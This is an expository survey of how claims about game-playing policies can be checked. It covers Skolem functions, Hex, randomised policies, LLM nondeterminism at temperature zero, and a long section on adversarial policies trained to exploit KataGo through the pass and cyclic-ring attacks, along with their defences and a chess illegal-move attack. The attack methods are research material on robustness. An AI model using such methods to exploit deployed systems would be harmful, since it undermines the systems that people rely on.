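Liberatore uses the pattern for a second proof that some optimal policies are long. If polynomial-size optimal policies always existed, deciding whether a good policy exists would be the same as deciding whether a small one exists. The first problem is PSPACE-hard and the second is in NP^PP, so PSPACE would be contained in NP^PP, which he considers unlikely.

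Littman and colleagues care most about plans of limited size, because a plan that is too long to write down is useless in practice. But a position claim is about whether a plan of any size works. A proof that no plan of a given size works therefore does not show that the goal is unreachable, just as a proof that no small circuit wins does not show that a position is lost.

### Skolem functions as strategies

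Logicians hand over strategies in the form of Skolem functions. A quantified Boolean formula is the formula game in logical notation. The label "there is" or "for all" on each variable shows which player sets it, and the "there is" player tries to make the condition that follows true. A Skolem function gives the value of one "there is" variable in terms of the "for all" variables that come before it. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026) explains that the formula is true exactly when some set of Skolem functions makes the condition hold whatever values the "for all" player chooses.

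One example is the formula "for all x there is a y such that for all u there is a v", with the condition that y differs from x and that v is true exactly when both y and u are true. The functions y = NOT x and v = (NOT x) AND u form a winning strategy. Substituting them leaves a condition on x and u alone, which holds for all four combinations of values. If y came before x, its value could not depend on x, and the other player would win by setting x equal to y.

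To check a strategy, a program substitutes the functions into the condition and searches for values of the remaining variables that make it false. *The QBF Gallery* (2015) describes doing this with one call to a satisfiability solver. Any such values are an exploit, meaning moves that let the other player beat the strategy. If there are none, the strategy wins. Checking the functions is in coNP, while deciding whether the formula is true is PSPACE-complete.

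A solver that has already decided a formula can often supply the functions too. *Solving QBF by Abstraction* (2016) gives a method for extracting them from a record of the solver's work, in time proportional to the record's length. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) presents a working protocol that lets a claimant convince a checker that a winning strategy is valid without revealing it.

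Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis?*, prove that some Skolem functions must be larger than any polynomial unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. In their proof, the inputs describe a network and a number k, and the outputs must mark k mutually connected points if such a group exists. Finding such a group is NP-hard, so Skolem functions of polynomial size would give small circuits for NP, and the hierarchy would collapse by the Karp-Lipton theorem. The proof needs only one "for all" followed by one "there is".

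Conversely, *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) shows that if NP has polynomial-size circuits, every Boolean formula has Skolem functions of polynomial size. An unconditional proof that some Skolem functions must be large would therefore also prove that NP has no small circuits, which no one has yet done. Small functions are often enough in practice. The method of Akshay and colleagues first generates polynomial-size candidates and checks them with a solver, and this stage alone handled a large majority of the public benchmarks they tried.

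### Hex

Hex, like Chomp, has a strategy-stealing proof that doesn't give the claimant a strategy to hand over. Two players take turns claiming cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. Exactly one player has succeeded when the board is full, so there are no draws. John Nash proved that the first player can force a win from the empty board.

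Suppose the second player in Hex had a winning strategy. The first player could claim any cell, pretend it was still empty, and follow that strategy from then on. If the strategy later called for that cell, the first player could claim any other empty cell and pretend the new one was empty instead. An extra cell never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and because draws are impossible, the first player has one.

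The stolen strategy does not exist, so nobody can follow it. Exhaustive search would work as a policy, since Nash's proof guarantees a winning first move, but known methods take exponential time. Demaine and Hearn note that giving a winning strategy with a polynomial description is an open problem.

Bodwin and Grossman asked whether strategy stealing can prove that a player wins even when the winning strategy is computationally hard to find. They started with a partly filled Hex board with Red to move. Reisch had proved that deciding the winner of such positions is PSPACE-complete. Their game uses two copies of this board and two extra tokens, r and b. A player wins by holding both tokens, by holding r with a red connection on either board, or by holding b with blue connections on both boards. Strategy stealing shows that the first player wins this game too.

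If the first player opens with b, the second must take r at once to stop the first player from getting both tokens. The first player then has to connect Blue's sides on both boards. If Blue can win the original position when Red starts, the first player can do this by answering each of the second player's moves on the same board. If Red can win, the second player waits for the first player to move on one board and then starts on the other, where Red's winning strategy works. Opening with b therefore wins exactly when Blue wins the original position. Finding a winning first move in this class of games is PSPACE-hard, even though a short proof shows that every game in the class has one.

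This does not prove that the empty Hex board is hard. Bodwin and Grossman point out that a good player might win from the start without ever reaching a hard position. The usual way of proving hardness also cannot readily be used, because there is only one empty board of each size, and a problem with one case per size cannot be NP-complete unless P equals NP. Bodwin and Grossman leave open whether a polynomial-size circuit, even one that is hard to find, can play Hex optimally. If someone found such a circuit, a checker could test it as a policy claim. Nash's proof would still be enough to show that the first player wins.

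## What changes when the policy is random or cannot be replayed

The checks so far have assumed that a fixed policy always responds to the same situation in the same way, but many real systems do not. Game programs pick some of their moves at random, and language models can give different answers to the same prompt. One recorded loss still refutes the claim that a policy never loses, but a claim about how often it loses needs other evidence and can be much harder to settle.

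### What determinism contributes

If a policy, its memory and its starting state are fixed, a list of moves beats it either every time or never, so one replay is enough to verify an exploit.

*Seeding for Success* (2025) gives the example of two deterministic chess programs, which play the same game every time they meet. Randomised programs also repeat their game if they restart from the same seeds, the numbers used to generate their random choices. *Learning opening books in partially observable games* (2016) therefore treats a randomised program as a probability distribution over deterministic ones, one for each seed. Its method plays different seeds against each other and keeps the best one for each colour. Fixing the seed makes a program replayable but also easier to attack, because a list of moves that beats the random version one time in ten may beat the fixed version every time.

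Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013 to test whether one learning program could play many Atari games. Its emulator was deterministic, so replaying a list of joystick actions always gave the same score. Machado and colleagues showed in 2018 that a program could score well by memorising such lists, without reacting to the screen. They recommended "sticky actions", where at each step the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. A list that changes action twenty times then runs exactly as written with probability 0.75^20, or about one time in 300. Scores from memorised lists fell sharply, because a player now had to react to what had happened in the game.

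### One loss still refutes "never loses"

A single loss disproves the claim that a random policy never loses. For a checker to replay the loss, the witness must list the policy's random choices as well as the opponent's moves. The checker feeds both into a copy of the policy. In a bounded game with a fast policy, this witness is still short, so "this random policy never loses" is in coNP, as it is for a deterministic policy.

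Records often leave out the random choices. If the checker can calculate the probability of each move the policy made, it only has to confirm that none is zero. This proves that the policy can lose in this way, even if the recorded game never took place. If the checker can't calculate the probabilities, for example because a company runs the system on its own servers, the refutation depends on the record being authentic. A log signed by the operator would be good evidence of this, unlike an anonymous screenshot.

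Failing to repeat a loss does not show that the record of it is false. A policy that loses one game in a thousand will win 100 games in a row about 90% of the time.

### Scripts and adaptive opponents

The claim "this policy loses less than one game in a hundred" is incomplete unless it specifies which opponents it covers. With a random policy, it matters whether the opponent can adapt during the game, as the four-stone game shows.

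Suppose a policy moves first from four stones and takes one or two with equal probability whenever both are legal. If it opens by taking two, the opponent takes the other two and wins. If it opens by taking one, the opponent's best reply is to take one, leaving two. The policy then wins half the time by taking both, and otherwise it leaves the last stone for the opponent. An opponent who adapts therefore wins with probability

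½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

An opponent following a script has to choose every move before the game starts. The script "take two" wins only if the policy opens by taking two, which has probability ½. The script "take one, then one" wins only if the policy takes one stone twice, which has probability ¼. The best script therefore wins half its games, so no script can refute the claim that this policy loses at most 60% of its games, even though the claim is false.

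In a longer game, the adaptive opponent chooses each move after seeing the policy's last random reply. Papadimitriou called these "games against nature" in 1985 and proved that, when the game's length is polynomial, deciding whether the opponent can win with more than a given probability is PSPACE-complete. A program can compute the opponent's best win rate in polynomial memory by exploring one branch at a time, taking the highest value at the opponent's turns and the average at the policy's.

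Randomness therefore removes the complexity advantage that policy claims had over position claims in bounded games, at least for win rates against adaptive opponents.

Evaluating one scripted exploit is easier, because the opponent has no choices left and only chance remains. This is the same problem as evaluating a plan that is a fixed sequence of actions, for which Littman and colleagues prove the same results as for acyclic plans. For fast random policies in bounded games, the questions compare as follows:

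| Question | Complexity | Practical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the policy ever lose? | NP-complete | One loss with the random choices recorded |
| Does this script win more than a given share of games? | PP-complete | Repeated games with the script |
| Does any script win more than that share? | NP^PP-complete | A search for scripts, then fresh games with the best one |
| Can an adaptive opponent win more than that share? | PSPACE-complete | A trained adversary, which gives a lower bound |

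PP-completeness is only a limited obstacle for a tester, because the hard cases have win rates extremely close to the threshold. About 18,000 independent games are enough to estimate any script's win rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however large the board.

Sampling doesn't solve the problem of adaptive opponents in the same way, because a tester has to find the opponent's best strategy before measuring how well it does. Shamir proved that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof, in which a prover answers a checker's random questions and can usually convince the checker only if the claim is true. If we treat the checker as the random policy and the prover as its opponent, then even deciding whether the best possible win rate is above two thirds or below one third is PSPACE-hard.

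### What a number of games can show

Suppose a policy loses none of N independent games. If its true loss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on the loss rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

After 50 games without a loss, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the policy's loss rate is below 5.8%. Claiming a rate below one in a hundred takes 299 games without a loss, or 473 games with one loss. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million games without a loss, and no number of games can show that the policy never loses. The 95% confidence level means that a policy whose loss rate was at or above the limit would produce a record this good at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

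Wang and colleagues do this kind of calculation for ELF OpenGo, a Go program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They give a lower limit of 83.16% for its win rate, which is 0.025^(1/20) because their interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Putting the whole 5% at the lower end would give 86.1%.

Their adversary won 36 of 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits (positions the program examines before each move). The observed win rate is 72%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 57.5% to 83.8%. This interval contains every true win rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of 36 or more wins and at least a 2.5% chance of 36 or fewer. Against KataGo at one million visits, the adversary won 41 of 50 games, which gives an interval from 68.6% to 91.4%. The two intervals overlap a great deal, so these results alone can't establish that the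 extra search helped KataGo.

All these figures are valid only if the games are independent and conditions stay the same. A thousand games between two deterministic programs from the same starting position will all be identical, so they provide no more evidence than one game. The figures also apply only to the opponents in the test.

### Language models at temperature zero

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the system chooses among them. At temperature zero the system always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

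In practice, a model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that they had sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 usually gives zero, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such differences are normally tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Every later token depends on that choice, so the answers can become increasingly different.

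*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes He and colleagues' explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs, which rounding alone doesn't explain. Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control which other requests arrive at the same moment.

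Besides batching, another cause is prefix caching, in which a server reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied its effects by sending every request alone, one after another. Prefix caching changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, amplified the resulting differences. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

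*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of graphics processor and with different batch sizes. Probabilities close to zero or one hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. The variation was similar across models. This variation also affects text generated at higher temperatures, so recording the random seed does not guarantee the same output.

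Operators can remove much of this variation, but doing so can slow the server. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the relevant calculations so that the result for one request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the slowdown on a busy server. Ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh request that required deterministic output slowed the whole batch to about 415 tokens a second, 56% less than eleven ordinary requests produced.

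Newer methods reduce the overhead of determinism. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, checks it, and goes back to correct any differences. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that LLM-42's overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs determinism. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work to controlled sizes so that other requests can't change the order of the arithmetic. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant method across three large models. Published overhead figures can be incomplete, though. *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that the performance tests for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, ran with prefix caching turned off.

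These causes also complicate the sampling calculations above, because other users' traffic doesn't vary randomly with fixed odds. It may differ between a test at night and ordinary use the next morning, so a loss rate measured in the test may not hold in ordinary use. Counting the batch and the stored work as part of the policy's input can make the policy fixed again, but a tester then has to know what they were.

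### What to record

An investigator who wants to replay an AI failure exactly needs more than the prompt and the answer. The record should contain:

- the exact version of the model, including any quantization
- the full input, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, files and the system's stored memory
- the temperature and other sampling settings, with the random seed
- the versions of the serving software and its numerical routines, and the type and number of processors
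- the batch sizes and the state of the prefix cache, unless the server ran in a mode that makes them irrelevant
- every action the system took and every response it received from tools, websites and people, in order and with times
- the tokens it produced, preferably with their probabilities

Logged responses matter most for an agent that acts over many steps. A website may have changed by the time someone investigates, so a replay has to supply the old responses from the log instead of contacting the site again. If the rerun departs from the original, the logged responses may no longer fit the agent's actions. Token probabilities show whether the departure began where the top tokens were almost equally likely, which would make rounding a plausible cause.

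If some of this is missing, the record can still refute the claim "this system never does X", as long as people can trust the record. But they can't repeat the failure on demand, and to learn how often it happens, they have to run the system many times.

### Was KataGo deterministic in the published attacks?

KataGo's search was stochastic in these experiments. Wang and colleagues describe two sources of randomness and note that even a full simulation of KataGo may predict a different move from the one it plays.

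KataGo samples its final move with probability proportional to visits^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature. Its example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, starts τ at 0.5 and lowers it to 0.10 as the game goes on. If one move has 60 visits and the only other move has 40, the formula gives the first a 69% chance at 0.5 and a 98% chance at 0.10. The attacks did not use this file, but it shows how the randomness fades after the opening.

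The program also gives its neural network randomly chosen rotations and reflections of the board. A Go position has eight of these, all equivalent under the rules, but the network can evaluate them slightly differently.

Running several search threads at the same time can add further variation, because small timing differences change the order in which the threads explore positions. Wang and colleagues used one thread by default, but 10 threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, so that games would finish in a reasonable time. They note that using more threads at the same number of visits tends to weaken the program. The victim that lost 36 of 50 games was therefore probably somewhat weaker than one using ten million visits on a single thread.

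KataGo can be set up to play deterministically. One of its test logs, *rules.txt.log*, records a run in a deterministic testing mode with one search thread, fixed seeds for the search and the network, no random board orientation and no half-precision arithmetic. An investigator would also need the right code, because the researchers had used their own modified copy of KataGo, as one of them explained in a forum discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs*.

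The search budget is part of the policy too. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an earlier attack that tricked KataGo into passing stopped working once the program searched even a little. A replay with a different search budget would therefore test a different policy.

The website also publishes individual games, including six wins and two losses for the same adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary also samples its moves at random, so these records can't show which player caused the different results.

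"Replayable" can therefore mean two things for these attacks. Anyone can step through a published game, check that the moves were legal and confirm who won. If the record is genuine, one loss by KataGo refutes the claim that it never loses. Anyone can also run the adversary against KataGo again and expect a similar win rate, though not the same moves. David Wu, KataGo's creator, and other members of the computer Go community independently confirmed the main weakness in this second sense. Fixing every seed and setting would make a new game repeatable move for move, but the result would apply to only one of the many deterministic programs that KataGo can become when its randomness is fixed.

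## Experiments that attack frozen game-playing programs

Researchers can't search exhaustively for exploits in Go, so they train a second program, called the adversary, to beat the frozen program under test, called the victim. Adversaries that play badly have beaten some of the strongest Go programs, which disproves the claim that those programs never lose.

### How an adversary trains against KataGo

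KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of future positions and adds about one position per visit. To decide where to add it, the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

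Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions in the tree after c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, S is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, S(c) is the number after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried.

At the opponent's turns, KataGo's search applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view, as if KataGo were playing itself. Wang and colleagues changed this for their adversary. When the adversary's search reaches one of KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a move from the resulting probabilities. The adversary therefore plans against the replies KataGo is likely to make, even if a better player would reply differently.

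The researchers needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but they did not use its weights. Their adversary started from random weights, and its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. It learned only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. A random network loses almost every game to a strong one, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one when the adversary was winning more than half its games. Later they also increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

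This procedure approximates a best response, because the adversary is trained only to beat the frozen victim. The adversary still falls short of an exact best response, which might win more often. Its network is small, its training stops after a limited number of games, and its search assumes that the victim plays straight from its network without searching. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but against a victim with 4,096 visits, this adversary needs about 4,096 times as much compute.

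A Go program trained for long enough could in principle beat KataGo simply by being stronger, which would not reveal a specific weakness. The researchers therefore also measured how much computing the adversary needed and checked whether it lost to players KataGo can beat.

### The pass attack and its patch

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these matches score the board almost exactly as it stands, so a few stray stones in an opponent's territory can cancel most of that territory's value. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. When KataGo passed, the adversary also passed and won.

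This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and the winning margin it predicted averaged 134.5 points.

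Some people objected that KataGo had passed as a sensible human would, and had lost only on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on variants of the rules used in these games and was set to play by them. A claim that a program never loses depends on the rules that define losing, and KataGo lost these games under the rules it was given.

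The researchers patched the victim by forbidding it to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch hardly affected ordinary play. The patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits. Search also weakened the attack, and the adversary won only 8% of games against an unpatched KataGo with 16 visits, even when it simulated the victim's search.

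But the patched program was a new policy with its own weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last empty points and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass can run out of other moves and have to play there. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

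### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained against the patched program and found a different exploit. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network usually puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

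The adversary always used 600 visits per move:

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits. At ten million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute they estimate was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's estimated compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

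These results also give a rough lower bound on exploitability. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second, so draws are impossible and the same colour always wins under perfect play. Two perfect players who each took both colours equally often would therefore each win half their games. If the adversary also took each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate against the unpatched program is 47.3 percentage points above that baseline, out of a possible 50.

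More search helped KataGo but did not protect it from the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. In a sample of its games against KataGo with ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves separated KataGo's last chance from the capture, compared with 6.4 in a sample where KataGo used less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

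The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. Its search still simulated KataGo, so it predicted the wrong replies. The best human players almost never beat such programs, so even these few wins are unusual.

Pelrine had more success playing without a computer's help. After studying the adversary's games, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since used the method against several more programs. The exploit is therefore a general plan that a person can learn and adapt, rather than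 a fixed sequence of moves.

### Beating KataGo while losing to beginners

A novice among the researchers played the cyclic adversary twice, once with each colour, and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played the public on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. No single ranking by strength can fit these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, and beginners beat the adversary.

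The adversary's wins disprove the claim that KataGo never loses, but they don't show that the adversary's moves were good. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, KataGo estimated before move 10 that it had a more than 90% chance of winning, and the human analyst agreed that it had a large advantage. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The adversary had played the opening badly, and KataGo's estimate was reasonable.

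These are an expert's unproven judgements about individual positions, and the game record alone would not establish them. The beginners' wins would not establish them either, because they show only that the adversary can lose.

The researchers also built a position in which a short proof shows that Black can win, but KataGo, a superhuman program, often loses as Black even without an adversary. Black has several separate groups that would trap a large white group if they were connected. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects them at once, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. This rule is enough to prove that the position is a win for Black, but not that a particular program will win from it. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games, probably because a single failure to answer White is fatal and the plan takes many moves.

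Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to attack a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Their adversary also used the victim's policy in its search and trained against increasing amounts of victim search. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. The replica's strength is uncertain because the program is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with three players of known strength, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The attack on KataGo is therefore better evidence that a clearly superhuman program can have an exploit that takes little compute to find. The AlphaZero result shows that the weakness also exists in another team's software.

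### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer David Wu added cyclic positions to the program's training. KataGo learns by playing itself, and about 0.08% of these games now started from positions he had selected from the adversary's games. He also added variants in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, which are the empty points next to a group. A group is captured when it has no liberties left.

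The new training worked against the original adversary. The adversary had won all 50 games against the last network from before the change, at 200 visits. Against a network from May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits.

But the retrained network was a new policy, and the old adversary's failure against it showed only that one exploit no longer worked. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks. It then won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but built them in a different part of the board. It also became weaker against the older KataGo, with its win rate falling from 97.3% to 55.8%.

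Attacking had also come to require more compute. The researchers guessed from the trend that a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days. They considered it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, KataGo would take too much compute to exploit.

### Three further defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences could stop newly trained adversaries.

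First, they attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on cyclic positions for longer. Against the December 2023 network, one adversary found an exploit that did not involve rings. It induced KataGo to sacrifice two stones and then rely on recapturing one stone. The superko rule forbade that capture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survived. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and the sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

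Another adversary beat the same network with a new version of the cyclic attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the new cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

The second defence automated this contest for nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous adversary at 256 visits. The final adversary still beat the final victim, as did two others that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One of these started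 from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, but it learned to use them.

This defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network, which had no special training against attacks, beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The final adversary won 59% of games against the same victim. That win rate alone would not distinguish the adversary from a good Go player, but its wins are still evidence of an exploit because training it took much less compute than training the 2022 network, and it used only 600 visits.

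The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information crosses the board in small steps. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it matched top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A version trained to beat it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

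In the table, the share of computing includes all the training behind each adversary, including that of any earlier adversary it was copied from. The original adversary's share is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that training KataGo used more computing than Wang and colleagues estimated.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the victim's |
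|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone sacrifice | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
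| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Some attacks weakened sharply when the victim searched more. The new cyclic attack on the nine-round victim won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. The two-stone sacrifice was also much less effective at high visit counts.

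The vision transformer's figure of 467% includes 2,223 GPU-days of adversary training carried over from the original attack. The victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The adversary's extra training took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's total. An attacker who already had the original adversary would need only that extra training, but one who started from nothing would need far more compute than the victim's developers used.

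### A claim about a whole training procedure

After so many successful attacks, it is tempting to conclude that every policy this training produces has a cheap exploit. This claim is about a training procedure instead of a single program. It needs numbers for "cheap" and for how often the exploit must work:

For every network π that the procedure produces, there is an adversary that needs at most a fraction c of π's training and beats π in at least a fraction w of games.

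If c is 30%, w is 40%, and the victim uses 4,096 visits, then the 2022 network, the three later KataGo networks and the nine-round victim all fit the claim. The vision transformer does not, because its adversary took too much compute in total. At 65,536 visits, the best attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games, so that network would no longer fit the claim. The claim therefore has to specify how many visits the victim uses.

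Each successful attack proves the claim for one network. But the training procedure could produce a practically unlimited number of networks, depending on its random choices, the size of the network and the length of training. If the four official KataGo networks were independent random samples, four successful attacks would show with 95% confidence only that more than 47% of such networks have an exploit that takes little compute to find. The four networks come from one long training run and share much of their training data, so they are not independent.

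The claim is also hard to refute. To do so, someone would have to establish another policy claim, that no adversary trained with little compute can beat a particular network at the required rate. A failed attack does not prove this. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries in some middle rounds did poorly against the victims they had trained on, but the final adversary beat all of those victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training, and that their victims were no more robust than the final victim.

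Proving the claim for all networks would require an argument about how the training works, and theory does not provide one. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable policy, so the claim can hold only for training with realistic limits.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much computing as the defences. They suggest that a faster way of generating varied attacks, or networks that generalise better from each one, might eventually close the gap. They also propose defences that keep updating the victim while an attacker is learning to beat it. The victim would then no longer be a fixed policy, and an exploit against one version might fail against the next.

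### Why rings of stones cause mistakes

Knowing why the networks fail would support a general claim better than breaking a few more of them. Wang and colleagues report an explanation proposed by David Wu. To judge whether a group is safe, a network has to combine information about liberties from all along the group. Wu suggests that when the group forms a ring, this information travels round the loop and the network can't detect when it has returned to a point it has already covered. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

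Some evidence suggests that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The change left the best moves and the safety of the groups the same and altered the score by at most one point, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. The differences were concentrated in a few parts of one layer, and training on cyclic positions changed the same parts. These measurements show where in the network the error appears, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

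Wu also suggested that convolutional networks may learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues designed their vision transformer to test this idea. It lost too, so the weakness does not require a convolutional network, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with the same weakness is unlikely to learn to build rings or attack them. They did not test this explanation by training a comparable program without self-play. Neither explanation accounts for the two-stone sacrifice, which involves no ring.

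The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues left these out because their software could not yet run them. The successful attacks and partial defences do not show how these networks, or those of 2025 and 2026, would fare. Each is a new policy, so someone would have to train an adversary against it to find out.

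### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

An exploit can aim to make a model play an illegal move rather than to win the game. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) attacked models that had learned chess only from lists of moves, as a language model learns from text. They tested whether each model was sound, meaning that it plays a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available.

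Soundness is a claim about the policy, and a single list of moves can refute it. A checker plays through the list to confirm that the earlier moves are legal, runs the model to confirm its reply, and looks up whether the rules allow that reply, without having to judge who is winning. Unlike the record of a lost game, this check also identifies the model's mistake, since playing an illegal move is always an error when a legal one is available.

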